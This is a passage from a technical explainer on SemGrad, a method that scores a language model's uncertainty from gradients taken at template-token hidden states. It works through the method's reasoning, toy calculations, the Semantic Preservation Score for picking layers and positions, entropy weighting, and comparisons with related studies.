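The advantage over SAR is largest on AmbigQA and TruthfulQA, where many questions have several acceptable answers. This fits the claim that instability under paraphrase does not count harmless variation among valid answers. But the gain is almost as large on CoQA, where the paper instead attributes it to the supplied document tying the answer more firmly to the question.

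The score depends on entropy as well as instability, because it multiplies the shift at each token by the entropy of the original distribution there. Entropy also predicts errors, so it could account for some of the AUROC. One comparison suggests that the shifts matter too. The AUROC dropped sharply when the researchers replaced a random word of the question with its antonym instead of paraphrasing the question. The entropy weights come from the original question and were the same in both conditions, so the drop must come from the shifts.

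Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, tested the same idea by sampling. They sampled 12 answers per question from GPT-3.5, either all from one wording or spread over several paraphrases. On 1,000 TriviaQA questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.801 with one wording and 0.831 with three samples from each of four paraphrases. Their own score, based on how widely the answers scatter in an embedding space, rose from 0.835 to 0.874. Paraphrasing did not lower the model's accuracy, whereas changing the temperature improved the scores but made the model less accurate. Sampling from new wordings therefore helped more than sampling again from the same one, so the answers to a single wording do not contain all the available information about errors.

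The benefit depended on the model's training. For the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, spreading the samples over six paraphrases raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.792 to 0.836. For the base version, which was not trained on human feedback, the AUROC rose only from 0.875 to 0.881, and it barely changed on a second dataset, Natural Questions. Cox and colleagues infer that training on human feedback makes models more sensitive to wording. Li and colleagues tested SemGrad only on instruction-tuned models, where paraphrases may reveal more.

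A model's answers can also be correct but unstable under paraphrase. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), a medical model that answers questions about chest X-rays changed 74% of its predictions under paraphrase before fine-tuning, yet 78.7% of its answers were correct. If both figures cover the same questions, at least half of its answers were correct and unstable. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found that rewording changed 8–23% of the answers of four pathology models but had no detectable effect on accuracy. This second finding is compatible with the argument, because accuracy stays the same if the changes fall on questions where the model is guessing and as many guesses become right as become wrong.

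Stable errors are common on some tasks. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) reports that models in a causal reasoning test repeated the same wrong answer across paraphrases on 60–75% of questions. The paper attributes this to ambiguity in the questions, but a shared misconception would produce the same pattern.

These results support the claim that, in ordinary question answering, answers that change under paraphrase are more likely to be wrong. They do not show that a gradient measures this change. Whether it does depends on what the gradient contains.

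### What the gradient contains

The chain rule gives the answer in three factors. Let **s** be a hidden state in the question and, as before, h the final hidden state, W the output matrix and z = Wh the logits. The slope of log p_y with respect to the logits is the error vector e_y − p, as in the output-layer formula. Since z = Wh, the slope with respect to h is

∇_h log p_y = Wᵀ(e_y − p)

The final hidden state in turn depends on **s** through all the layers in between. The Jacobian J is a table of slopes for this dependence. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which entry *i* of h changes when entry *j* of **s** changes. One more application of the chain rule gives

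∇_s log p_y = JᵀWᵀ(e_y − p)

The error vector thus travels backwards, first through the output matrix and then through the later layers. For an answer with several tokens, the gradient is a sum of such terms, one per token, each with its own error vector and Jacobian.

Computing J in full would take one backward pass for each entry of h, or thousands of passes. The score requires only the product, which can be computed in a single backward pass, as Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) note in *Jacobian Scopes*.

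The middle factor explains how a hidden-state gradient can ignore wording. Written out, with w_k for the row of W that belongs to token *k*,

Wᵀ(e_y − p) = w_y − Σ p_k w_k

The gradient at the hidden state is the chosen token's row of the output weights minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows. If all the probable tokens have similar rows, the chosen row is close to the average and the gradient is small, even when the probability is spread evenly among those tokens. The gradient for the output weights doesn't contain this difference between rows. Its L1 norm, 2(1 − p_y)‖h‖₁, is large whenever the chosen token has a low probability, even if the probable tokens have similar rows.

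### An example with two wordings

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens. A1 and A2 are two wordings of the right answer, both with the row (2, 0), and B is a wrong answer with the row (0, 2). To simplify the arithmetic, let **s** be the final hidden state, so that J is the identity.

At h = (2, 0), the logits are 4, 4 and 0. The model gives A1 and A2 a probability of 0.495 each and B 0.009, so nearly all the probability is on one meaning, split evenly between two wordings. The average row is (1.982, 0.018). Subtracting it from A1's row gives a gradient of (0.018, −0.018), with an L1 norm of 0.036. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

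| h | Answer | Probability | L1 norm, hidden state | L1 norm, output weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | A1, right | 0.495 | 0.036 | 2.02 |
| (1, 1) | A1, right by luck | 0.333 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| (0, 2) | B, wrong | 0.965 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

At h = (1, 1), each of the three tokens has probability 1/3, so the model is guessing. The norm of the hidden-state gradient is about 37 times as large as at (2, 0), while the norm of the output-weight gradient is only 1.3 times as large. The hidden-state gradient distinguishes knowledge from guessing, while the weight gradient mostly reflects the choice between A1 and A2. At h = (0, 2), the model is confidently wrong and both norms are small.

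The result at (2, 0) depends on A1 and A2 having identical rows, which real wordings seldom have. If one answer starts with "Paris" and another with "It", the rows for those tokens must differ for the model to choose between them. We can allow for this by giving h a third entry that decides the wording. The rows become (2, 0, 2) for A1, (2, 0, −2) for A2 and (0, 2, 0) for B. At h = (2, 0, 0), the probabilities are the same as before, but the gradient is now (0.018, −0.018, 2), with a norm of 2.04, so it again fully reflects uncertainty about wording.

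Suppose **s** is an earlier hidden state with two entries, which later layers copy into the first two entries of h, and the third entry of h does not depend on **s**. Changing **s** then does not affect the choice of wording. Multiplying the gradient by the transposed Jacobian Jᵀ removes its third entry, and the norm is again 0.036. The same calculation applies if A1 and A2 are two rivers instead of two wordings.

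So SemGrad's tolerance of several valid answers depends on the later layers, where the encoding of the question must affect which meanings are plausible without favoring one valid answer over another. A real model may have this structure at some hidden states but not others, so the choice of hidden state is important and has to be tested by experiment.

### Directions that change the meaning

Step 3 of the argument is that paraphrases produce nearby vectors. Step 4 relies on the converse, that nearby vectors correspond to paraphrases, which does not follow. A hidden state has thousands of entries, and the differences between a handful of paraphrases cover only a few of its directions. Moving it in many of the other directions could change what the question is about, and some directions may not correspond to any question.

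The gradient norm counts sensitivity to changes in every direction. The L1 norm is the largest first-order change in the log-probability when each entry of the hidden state can move by up to one unit in either direction. A model that understands the question should respond to some of these changes. "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the capital of Australia?" differ by one word, and a model that gave both the same answer would be stable but wrong on at least one of them. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) makes the same point about stability tests in general, so it separately checks that its measure changes when relevant evidence changes.

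Suppose a hidden state has two entries, and that rewording the question moves only the first while changing the country moves only the second. A knowledgeable model might have a gradient of (0.05, 1.5), since its answer hardly depends on the wording but depends strongly on the country. A model with vague associations might have (0.6, 0.3). The knowledgeable model's answer changes less when the question is reworded, but its gradient has the larger L1 norm, 1.55 against 0.9.

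Li and colleagues have two replies. One is that a sufficiently small move should preserve the meaning. But a gradient is a rate of change per unit of movement, so making the move smaller does not change it. The reply works better as a claim about the shape of the function. The log-probability of "Paris" has to fall a long way between the vectors for the France and Australia questions. If it is flat around each question the model knows and falls steeply only in between, the gradient at the France question is small in every direction. The toy model with "Paris" and "London" has this shape. Its gradient is about 1 where the two answers are equally probable and 0.036 where "Paris" has a probability of 0.982, though it is small there only because the probability is high.

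Their other reply is an experiment in which they computed the score at many different hidden states. It predicted errors best at the states that keep paraphrases together and different questions apart, as measured by their Semantic Preservation Score. They conclude that stability matters under changes that preserve meaning, not under arbitrary perturbations. The correlation is good evidence for choosing one hidden state over another, but it cannot show that the norm at the chosen state excludes directions that change the meaning, because the norm adds up every direction there too.

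This is a practical concern because the antonym test in *ESI* showed that changes of meaning can spoil a stability score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the hidden states may not isolate all semantic factors perfectly, and suggest that the resulting numerical instability is why SemGrad does less well than parameter gradients on questions with a single answer.

Adding up all directions also requires a common scale for them, which the model's behaviour does not determine. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, points out that one can apply any invertible linear transformation to a layer's hidden states, undo it in the next layer, and leave every output unchanged. Suppose two questions have gradients of (0.6, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4), with L1 norms of 0.7 and 0.6. Multiplying the first entry of the hidden state by 10 and dividing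 the weights that act on it by 10 leaves the model's answers unchanged, but the gradients become (0.06, 0.1) and (0.02, 0.4). Their norms are now 0.16 and 0.42, so the second question looks more uncertain than the first.

The gradient norm may work well in the coordinates that training settles on, but the stability argument does not explain why it should. The change in output between two actual paraphrases does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because changing coordinates alters the gradient and the distance between the paraphrases in ways that cancel out.

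### One answer and the whole distribution

The argument is about the stability of the output distribution, but the score is based on the log-probability of the single answer the model gave. The paper doesn't separately justify moving from one to the other. Much of the evidence for the stability argument comes from *ESI*, which compares whole distributions at each token of the answer.

A quantity called the Fisher information covers the whole distribution. At a hidden state, it is the matrix

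F = Σ p(y) g_y g_yᵀ

where g_y is the gradient of log p(y) with respect to the hidden state and the sum runs over all possible answers. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the trace of F is Σ p(y)‖g_y‖², the expected squared length of the gradient. SemGrad, apart from its choice of norm and its weighting of tokens, keeps one term of this sum.

The Fisher information F determines how much the distribution changes when the hidden state moves. For a small move δ, the KL divergence between the old and new distributions is approximately ½δᵀFδ, with no term proportional to δ, just as for changes in the weights. In the three-token example, moving from h = (1, 1) to (1.1, 0.9) gives a predicted divergence of 0.0178 and an actual one of 0.0169. The formula also holds in real models. Picozzi compared predicted and measured divergences for next-token distributions in 11 language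 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The 99 ratios had a median of 1.000 and all lay between 0.948 and 1.224.

Liu and colleagues show that if δ has a fixed length and a random direction, the average divergence is proportional to the trace. The trace is therefore a natural measure of how unstable the distribution is under arbitrary small moves. It does not measure instability under paraphrase, because δ would then have to follow the directions in which paraphrases differ.

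*Fisher-Preserving Guidance* (2026), a paper on controlling diffusion models, explains that the meaning of a large Fisher information depends on which quantity varies. If it is a parameter to be estimated, as in statistics, high sensitivity means that the data allow a precise estimate. High sensitivity to the input of a fixed model means instead that small disturbances change the output.

The table compares the single-answer score with the trace in the three-token example. The single-answer column contains squared lengths so that it has the same units as the trace.

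| h | State of the model | Squared gradient length, given answer | Trace of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | Knows the meaning | 0.0007 | 0.07 |
| (1, 1) | Guessing | 0.89 | 1.78 |
| (0, 2) | Confidently wrong | 0.010 | 0.27 |

The two columns rank the cases in the same order, but they differ greatly for the confident error. Its single-answer value is 89 times smaller than the value for guessing, but its trace is only 6.5 times smaller. Almost all of the trace at (0, 2) comes from A1 and A2, the answers the model did not give. Their gradients have an L1 norm of 3.86, compared with 0.14 for B. This imbalance is unavoidable because the gradients at a hidden state, each multiplied by the model's probability for that answer, add up to zero, as they do for the model's weights. An answer with nearly all the probability must therefore have a small gradient, even if the other answers have large ones.

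For a single token, computing the trace takes little more than the logits and the derivatives of the later layers. For a whole answer, the sum runs over every possible string, and estimating it requires sampling answers, which SemGrad is meant to avoid. Some approximations may take less computation. To find which input tokens influence a prediction, Liu and colleagues computed the direction in the final hidden state to which the next-token distribution is most sensitive, then backpropagated only that direction in a single pass. On benchmarks with six models, their methods for the whole distribution outperformed established gradient-based methods in 10 of 12 settings. They were not measuring uncertainty, so this shows only that the approach is computationally practical.

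### Dependence on confidence

Li and colleagues describe SemGrad as independent of how sharply the model's output distribution concentrates on one answer. They use this to explain why it does well on TruthfulQA, where a sharp distribution is a poor guide to correctness. The three-token example supports half of this description by showing that a spread-out distribution need not produce a high score. At (2, 0), the probability is split almost evenly between two tokens, but the norm of the hidden-state gradient is tiny.

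A sharp distribution, however, forces the score down. The gradient at the final hidden state is the average of the differences w_y − w_k, weighted by the probabilities p_k. The difference is zero for the chosen token itself, and the other tokens have a total probability of 1 − p_y. Hence

‖∇_h log p_y‖₁ ≤ (1 − p_y) × D

where D is the largest L1 distance between the chosen token's row and any other row. In the example, D is 4. At (0, 2), the limit is 0.035 × 4 = 0.14, and the gradient reaches it. At (2, 0), the limit is 2.02 and the gradient is far below it. As p_y approaches 1, the limit approaches zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

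At an earlier hidden state, the Jacobian J multiplies this gradient and could enlarge it. For a confident error to keep a high score, the slopes in J would have to grow as fast as 1 − p_y shrinks. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.999 instead of 0.9, the slopes would have to be about 100 times as large. The stability argument gives no reason to expect this, because a model that has firmly learned a misconception should be as insensitive to rewording as one that has learned a fact.

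SemGrad's weighting of tokens adds to the effect. Before taking the gradient, the method multiplies each token's log-probability by the entropy of the distribution at that token, to discount uninformative tokens. The entropy is 0.74 at (2, 0), where the model is undecided about wording, and 0.18 at (0, 2). With these weights, the norm is 0.027 for the right answer and 0.025 for the confident error, so the wrong answer scores as very slightly more certain. The weights have brought back some of the uncertainty about wording that the hidden-state gradient had removed. The example shows that the weighted score depends on sharpness, but with only three tokens it proves nothing about real models, and the weights consistently improved the results in Li and colleagues' experiments.

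Measurements on real paraphrases suggest a similar link. After fine-tuning, the chest X-ray model changed its answer on 114 of 861 questions, and the entropy of a single output predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.823. Much of that model's instability was therefore visible in the sharpness of its distribution. Li and colleagues report that confident errors are more common on SciQ than on TriviaQA, so sharpness is a less reliable guide on SciQ. SemGrad and the entropy-weighted parameter gradient perform about equally well on that dataset. Both scores contain the factor e_y − p, so neither can flag an error to which the model gives nearly all of the probability, unless we change the quantity being differentiated or the point at which it is evaluated.

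## At which token positions and layers should the gradient be taken?

The stability argument applies only to hidden states that encode the meaning of the question. *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* sets two requirements for a usable hidden state.

First, the hidden state must be one that the model uses to compute the answer. A separate embedding model might capture the question's meaning well, but the answer's probability does not depend on that model's vector, so there is no gradient to take.

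The hidden state must also depend on the whole question, and it should be similar for paraphrases and different for other questions. The first requirement rules out most positions, because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. In "What is the capital of France?", the hidden state at "capital" is identical to the one in "What is the capital of Australia?" at every layer. Only the positions from "France" onwards can encode the full question.

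These positions include several tokens that the user never typed. Instruction-tuned models receive each question inside a chat template, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as the tool that structures the exchange with the user. Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. In the Llama and Qwen templates printed in *From Noise to Diversity* (2026), the question is followed by a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens the next turn, and the word "assistant". The hidden states at all of these tokens can depend on the complete question.

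### The Semantic Preservation Score

Li and colleagues compare the candidates by their Semantic Preservation Score (SPS). It uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. This is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For one layer and one position, counted from the end of the input,

SPS = S_within − S_across

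S_within = (1/N) Σ_n [1/(K(K+1))] Σ_{i≠j} cos(h(x_n⁽ⁱ⁾), h(x_n⁽ʲ⁾))

S_across = [1/(N(N−1))] Σ_{n≠m} cos(h(x_n), h(x_m))

Here N is the number of questions, K is the number of paraphrases of each, x_n⁽⁰⁾ is the original wording of question *n*, and h(x) is the hidden state for input *x*. S_within is the mean similarity between versions of the same question, and S_across is the mean similarity between different questions in their original wording.

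Take two questions with one paraphrase each, and hidden states with two entries.

| Question | Original | Paraphrase | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France | (3, 4) | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Capital of Australia | (5, 0) | (4, −3) | 0.80 |

All four vectors have length 5, so each cosine is the dot product divided by 25. The mean cosine within questions is 0.88. The two originals have a dot product of 15 and a cosine of 0.60, so the SPS is 0.88 − 0.60 = 0.28. Without the subtraction, a position with almost the same vector for every input would get a nearly perfect score even though it encodes nothing about the question.

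Li and colleagues had DeepSeek write five paraphrases of each question in TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. They ran the originals and paraphrases through Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Mistral-Nemo 12B and compared the last ten input positions at each layer. The splits they tested contain 13,130 questions, which makes 78,780 prompts per model. This method requires no generated answers, correctness labels or backward passes.

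A poor paraphrase would lower S_within for reasons unrelated to the model. To check for this in a sample from TruthfulQA, an entailment model was used and accepted 90.08% of the paraphrases, while Llama 3 70B, asked whether the meaning was the same, accepted 98.72%. The true rate of faithful paraphrases is therefore uncertain by several percentage points. Bad paraphrases should lower S_within at every position, so they should affect the level of SPS more than the ranking of positions. The same check was not reported for SciQ or TriviaQA.

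### The positions and layers with the highest scores

Each model had one position with the highest average SPS, and it was the same on all three datasets. Li and colleagues call it the semantic-preserving token. It differs between models:

| Model | Semantic-preserving token |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Marker that opens the header naming the assistant |
| Qwen3 4B | Marker that opens the assistant's turn |
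| Mistral-Nemo 12B | Last token of the user's input |

The Llama and Qwen markers have the same function. Both also occur before the question, where they cannot encode it, so the gradient should be taken only at the final occurrence. Mistral's template has no marker that opens the assistant's turn, which may be why its best position is a different kind of token.

SPS at the semantic-preserving token was near zero in the lower layers and high in a band of adjacent layers in the deeper half. The peak of this band varied with the model and the dataset. Li and colleagues take the gradient at every layer from the first one above the middle to the second-to-last. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, these are the 15 hidden states from layer 17 to layer 31.

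They interpret the near-zero scores as a sign that lower layers mainly capture lexical features (which words are present). For a template marker, a more specific explanation is that it enters the network as the same vector in every prompt, and attention adds information about the question only gradually. Its hidden states in the first layers are therefore almost identical for all questions, so both averages are close to 1 and their difference is close to 0.

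### How a template token can affect the answer

The model does not generate the template markers, and the answer starts after the last one. A marker's hidden state can still influence the answer because later positions attend to it.

The hidden state at Qwen's opening marker after a middle layer feeds into the next layer at the same position, and attention in that layer also carries it to every later position, including those that produce the answer. It can influence the answer only if attention in some later layer carries information from the marker to a later position. Attention in each layer works on the previous layer's hidden states, so the hidden state after the second-to-last layer can influence the answer only through attention in the last layer.

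The gradient at the marker's hidden state after the last layer is exactly zero, because the answer's log-probability does not depend on that state. The model uses it only to predict the next token, which is always "assistant" and which the template has already supplied. Including this gradient would not change the ranking of answers or the AUROC. For Llama, it would add a sixteenth block, all zeros, to the average, which would multiply every score by 15/16.

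The last token of the prompt is an exception, because its last-layer hidden state predicts the first token of the answer. Li and colleagues say they leave out the last layer because they expect its hidden states to serve mainly for choosing the next token and to carry little of the question's meaning. That reason also applies to the last prompt token. *DRIFT* (2026), which proposes a detector for false answers, raises a similar concern that final-layer states are close to the token space and may have lost information about confidence.

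It is less clear why the opening marker should preserve meaning better than its neighbours. One reason may be that the model predicts the first word of the answer at the last token of the prompt, and answers to unrelated questions often start with the same word. This would make the hidden states of different questions more alike and lower the SPS. The token after the opening marker, by contrast, is the same for every question.

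Another possible explanation comes from *SepLLM* (2024), which speeds up language models by compressing each segment of text into the separator that ends it. *SepLLM* proposes that commas and full stops, because they are so frequent, exchange more attention with other tokens and come to summarise the segment before them. Training a model from scratch with this method forces separators into that role, because each token can attend only to nearby tokens, the separators and the first tokens. Ordinary chat models don't have this restriction.

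*What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) casts doubt on the same explanation for BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. Much of BERT's attention goes to its separator token, but from layer 5 onwards the gradients for that attention become very small, so changing the amount of attention hardly changes the output. The paper's speculative explanation is that an attention head attends to the separator when the head's own function does not apply. If chat markers worked like this, they would be a poor place to take the gradient. The high SPS at the Llama and Qwen markers is evidence that they do encode the question. A good AUROC would be weaker evidence, since the error vector e_y − p helps to predict mistakes wherever the gradient is taken.

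### Evidence on layers from other studies

Li and colleagues cite *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) for the claim about lexical features. That study trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of 25 models to recover each word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". In English, the linear classifiers' accuracy was between 0.8 and 1.0 in the first layers and fell with depth, though less in large generative models. This supports only the lexical half of the claim. The classifiers used the hidden state at the word itself, and their falling accuracy does not show that later layers represent the meaning of the whole question instead.

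Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, compared the hidden states of about 2,000 English sentences with those of one paraphrase of each. They recorded the hidden states at the last three tokens in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. Their similarity score measures how far sentences that are close neighbours in one set of vectors are also close neighbours in the other. It is 1 if the nearest neighbours coincide and 0 if the sets are unrelated. Randomly paired sentences scored 0 at every layer. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and it did not clearly fall until the last layer. Two much smaller models, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, showed the same pattern.

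These results support leaving out both the early layers and the last one. They give less support for placing the boundary exactly at the middle of the network, since the central layers that encode meaning most clearly lie on both sides of it. Acevedo and colleagues also found that the last token alone gave a weaker signal than several tokens together, which suggests that a gradient taken at one position may miss some of the meaning. Sentences with the same grammatical structure but different meanings remained similar at all depths, so the layers that encode meaning also encode syntax, and a gradient norm at those layers combines sensitivity to both.

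### A weakness of cosine similarity

SPS can also be low at a hidden state that does encode the meaning. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between hidden states. If every vector in the example about the two capitals had a third entry of 100, the differences between the questions would stay the same, but all the cosines would rise above 0.99 and the SPS would drop from 0.28 to 0.0007.

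Some models do have such entries. Li and Subramani report values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. It is unknown whether Qwen3 4B has them at the positions that matter, but SPS values from different models, or from layers with and without such outliers, are not directly comparable. Acevedo and colleagues' neighbour-based measure avoids the problem in the example, because adding the same constant to every vector does not change the distances between them. Subtracting the average hidden state before computing the cosines would also remove the problem.

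### Does a higher SPS give a better uncertainty score?

Li and colleagues found that SemGrad predicts errors best at hidden states with a high SPS, using the last five input positions of Llama and Qwen. They computed the uncertainty score at each layer for these positions and compared its AUROC with the SPS of the same hidden state. They call the correlation strong but give no coefficient in the text.

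The comparison covers well over a hundred hidden states for Llama alone, but they are far from independent. Each layer only adds a correction to the vector, so a change at layer 20 carries over to layer 21, and the gradients at the two layers largely overlap. SPS also rises with depth, so anything else that improves the score in deeper layers would produce a correlation. A sharper test would compare positions within the same layer. In the usual form of both templates, about five tokens follow the question, so the experiment mostly compares template tokens. It did not include Mistral-Nemo, where the best position is in the user's own text.

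Li and colleagues tested the choice more directly in ablations, changing one component of the method at a time. Gradients at the semantic-preserving token consistently did better than gradients at the last token of the prompt. Changing the range of layers had mixed effects across models and datasets, as one would expect if the layers with high SPS vary. The top half of the layers gave the most stable results, so it is a reasonable default, though not necessarily the best range for every model.

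A small difference in AUROC between two token positions is weak evidence that one is better, unless it is consistent across models and datasets. With the default choice, Llama has an AUROC of 0.694 on TruthfulQA. For 817 questions, the sampling error of that value is about 0.018 by a standard approximation. Two positions tested on the same questions share much of this error, so their difference is more precise than either value, but a gap of 0.01 in one model on one dataset could still easily be due to chance.

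If the score worked almost as well at a hidden state with a low SPS, most of its performance would have to come from what all the gradients share, chiefly the error vector, rather than from the encoding of meaning. The score would also be easier to use in practice, since a slightly wrong position would reduce performance only a little. For scale, replacing the entropy-weighted gradient for the output weights with the default hidden-state gradient raises Llama's AUROC on TruthfulQA by 0.055.

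Other methods choose hidden states by how well they predict semantic uncertainty. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained classifiers to predict semantic entropy from hidden states and found that mid-to-late layers worked, even at the last input token, before the model had generated anything. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) also uses the final token of the prompt, and picks the single layer that best predicts the model's semantic uncertainty. Choosing a layer this way requires sampled answers for a set of questions, whereas SPS requires only paraphrases. Neither method takes a gradient, so a layer that works for them may not work for SemGrad.

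### Using a new model or chat template

The token was different for each of the three models, so anyone using SemGrad with another model has to measure SPS again. The paraphrases can be reused because they don't depend on the model, but their hidden states have to be recomputed using the new model's template.

Changing the template can require the same work even if the model stays the same. For Qwen3 with thinking mode turned off, the template printed in *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) has an empty pair of reasoning markers after the word "assistant". These extra tokens push the opening marker further from the end of the prompt. A program that always takes, for example, the third token from the end would compute the gradient at a different token without warning. Searching for the last occurrence of the opening marker is safer.

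Instructions can also shift the position. *Lend Me Your Eyes*, which uses language models to produce text embeddings, places an instruction after the text and ends the user's turn with "Answer in one word." With a prompt like this, Mistral-Nemo's last user token would belong to the instruction instead of the question. That token could still encode the question through attention, but its SPS would have to be measured.

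The stability across datasets is encouraging, but all three consist of short questions. Li and colleagues did not test whether the same token remains best when a prompt contains a long document or several earlier turns of conversation. Thinking mode adds another difficulty, because the model writes its reasoning between the marker and the answer. Taking the gradient at the marker would hold that reasoning fixed, even though rewording the question could have changed it.

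## How is the score computed, step by step?

Once the Semantic Preservation Score has fixed the token position for a model, SemGrad can score any answer the model gives. The calculation in *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* has five steps:

1. Let the model answer the question by greedy decoding.
2. At each token of the answer, compute the entropy of the model's distribution over the vocabulary.
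3. Multiply each token's log-probability by the entropy at that token, and add up the products.
4. Treating the entropies as constants, run a backward pass to get the gradient of this sum with respect to the hidden states at the chosen position, from the first layer above the middle to the second-to-last.
5. Take the mean of the absolute values of all the entries of the gradient.

As a formula,

SemGrad = (1/d) ‖∇_s Σ_t ω_t log p(y_t | y_<t, x)‖₁

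| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The question, inside its chat template |
| y_t | Token number *t* of the answer |
| y_<t | The answer's tokens before number *t* |
| ω_t | Entropy of the distribution from which the model chose y_t |
| s | The chosen hidden states, joined end to end into one vector |
| ∇_s | Gradient with respect to s |
| ‖ ‖₁ | L1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries |
| d | Number of entries in s |

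In Llama 3.1 8B, each hidden state has 4,096 entries, so the 15 chosen layers give d = 61,440. Dividing by d does not change how SemGrad ranks one model's answers, but it matters for HybridGrad, which adds two scores computed from different numbers of entries.

In pseudocode:

```
states, logits = model(prompt + answer)      # one forward pass
total = 0
for each position t in answer:
    q = softmax(logits[t - 1])               # distribution over token t
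    w = stop_gradient(entropy(q))
    total += w * log(q[answer[t]])
chosen = [states[layer][position] for layer in L/2 + 1 ... L - 1]
score = mean(abs(gradient(total, chosen)))
```

The answer is already known, so a single forward pass gives the distributions for all its tokens. The same code would work on a sampled or human-written answer, although Li and colleagues tested only greedy answers. Because of a software quirk, their implementation computes gradients at every input position, which slows it down.

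### Holding the entropy weights fixed

The entropies also depend on the hidden states. If backpropagation took this into account, the gradient for each token would have two terms:

∇(ω log p) = ω∇log p + log p ∇ω

The first term measures how the probability of the given token responds to a change in the hidden state, and the second measures how the entropy responds. In the toy model with "Paris" and "London", where the logit is 2h, "Paris" has a probability of 0.8 at h = 0.693. The entropy there is 0.50 and the gradient of log p is 0.40, so the first term is 0.20. The second term is −0.223 × −0.444, or 0.10, and would make up a third of the total. Stopping the gradient at the entropy removes this term and leaves ω as a plain multiplier.

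### Weighting tokens by entropy

Many tokens in an answer add little to its meaning, and they can obscure the signal from the tokens that matter more. Earlier methods use a second model to find the important tokens. TokenSAR, the part of SAR that weights tokens, removes each token in turn and uses a BERT-style model to measure how much the meaning changes. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) gives a formula in which each token's weight is its share of the total change, so the weights add up to one.

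Li and colleagues instead use the entropy at each token, which requires no second model. They reason that uninformative tokens, such as function words and word fragments, have low entropy. For example, if a tokenizer splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", the second piece is nearly certain once the model has chosen the first.

This example uses invented gradients. The answer "It's Canberra." is split into four tokens, and s has only two entries. At each step, one alternative token has all the remaining probability.

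| Token | Probability | Entropy ω | Gradient of log p | Gradient times ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.95 | 0.20 | (0.10, −0.10) | (0.020, −0.020) |
| 's | 0.98 | 0.10 | (−0.04, 0.06) | (−0.004, 0.006) |
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.61 | (0.60, −0.30) | (0.366, −0.183) |
| . | 0.99 | 0.06 | (0.01, 0.02) | (0.001, 0.001) |
| Sum | | | (0.67, −0.32) | (0.383, −0.196) |

The score is (0.383 + 0.196)/2 = 0.29. Summing the absolute values in each row shows how much each token contributes. "Canberra" accounts for 73% of the total without the weights and 91% with them.

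However, a token with high entropy is not always informative. Suppose the model is equally likely to start with "It" or "Canberra". The probability of "It" drops to 0.5 and its entropy rises to 0.69. Since 1 − p is now ten times as large, so is the gradient, at (1.00, −1.00). The score rises from 0.29 to 0.96, even though the model has no more uncertainty about the city. The weights make this problem worse, since without them the score would rise proportionally less, from 0.50 to 1.40. The later layers could prevent the problem by making the choice of wording independent of the hidden states in s.

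The two kinds of weight also differ for a factual token that the model predicts confidently. If the model answers "Sydney" with a probability of 0.99 and one alternative has the remaining 0.01, the entropy weight is only 0.06. TokenSAR would still give "Sydney" a large weight, because removing it changes the meaning of the answer.

### Ordinary entropy inside the score

Token entropy can also be used by itself as an uncertainty measure. *U-Space* (2026) lists its mean and maximum over an answer's tokens among standard scores. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) calls the mean the simplest estimate and notes that it takes little compute but compares tokens rather than meanings.

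The weights make SemGrad's score depend on token entropy as well as on gradients. If two answers have the same gradients at every token, but the entropies in one are four times as large as in the other, its score is also four times as large. TokenSAR's weights cannot have this effect because they always add up to one. Part of SemGrad's performance could therefore come from entropy alone. The eleven baselines in the main experiment do not include the mean token entropy of the greedy answer, although SemGrad already computes those entropies.

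Li and colleagues tested SemGrad without the weights and report that it consistently performed worse. *SemGrad*, a summary of the paper on the PaperNotes website, reports that removing the weights lowers the AUROC for Llama from 0.694 to 0.690 on TruthfulQA and by 0.034 on TriviaQA. These figures are second-hand, and the summary is wrong that GPT wrote the paraphrases, but its value for the full method matches the paper's.

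The loss on TruthfulQA is too small to mean much for one model and 817 questions. The loss on TriviaQA is much larger than chance would explain, since the sampling error on its 11,313 test questions is about 0.004. TriviaQA is also the dataset on which a sharp distribution best predicts a correct answer, so the weights may help there mainly by adding entropy as a second predictor.

The results for the parameter gradients complicate this explanation. ParaGrad differs from the adapted ExGrad only in its entropy weights and a constant factor, so comparing them also tests the weights. ParaGrad has the higher AUROC for all nine combinations of model and dataset. On average, the weights raise the AUROC from 0.743 to 0.750 on SciQ, from 0.834 to 0.848 on TriviaQA and from 0.641 to 0.670 on TruthfulQA. Here the largest gain is on TruthfulQA, where a sharp distribution is least reliable as a guide.

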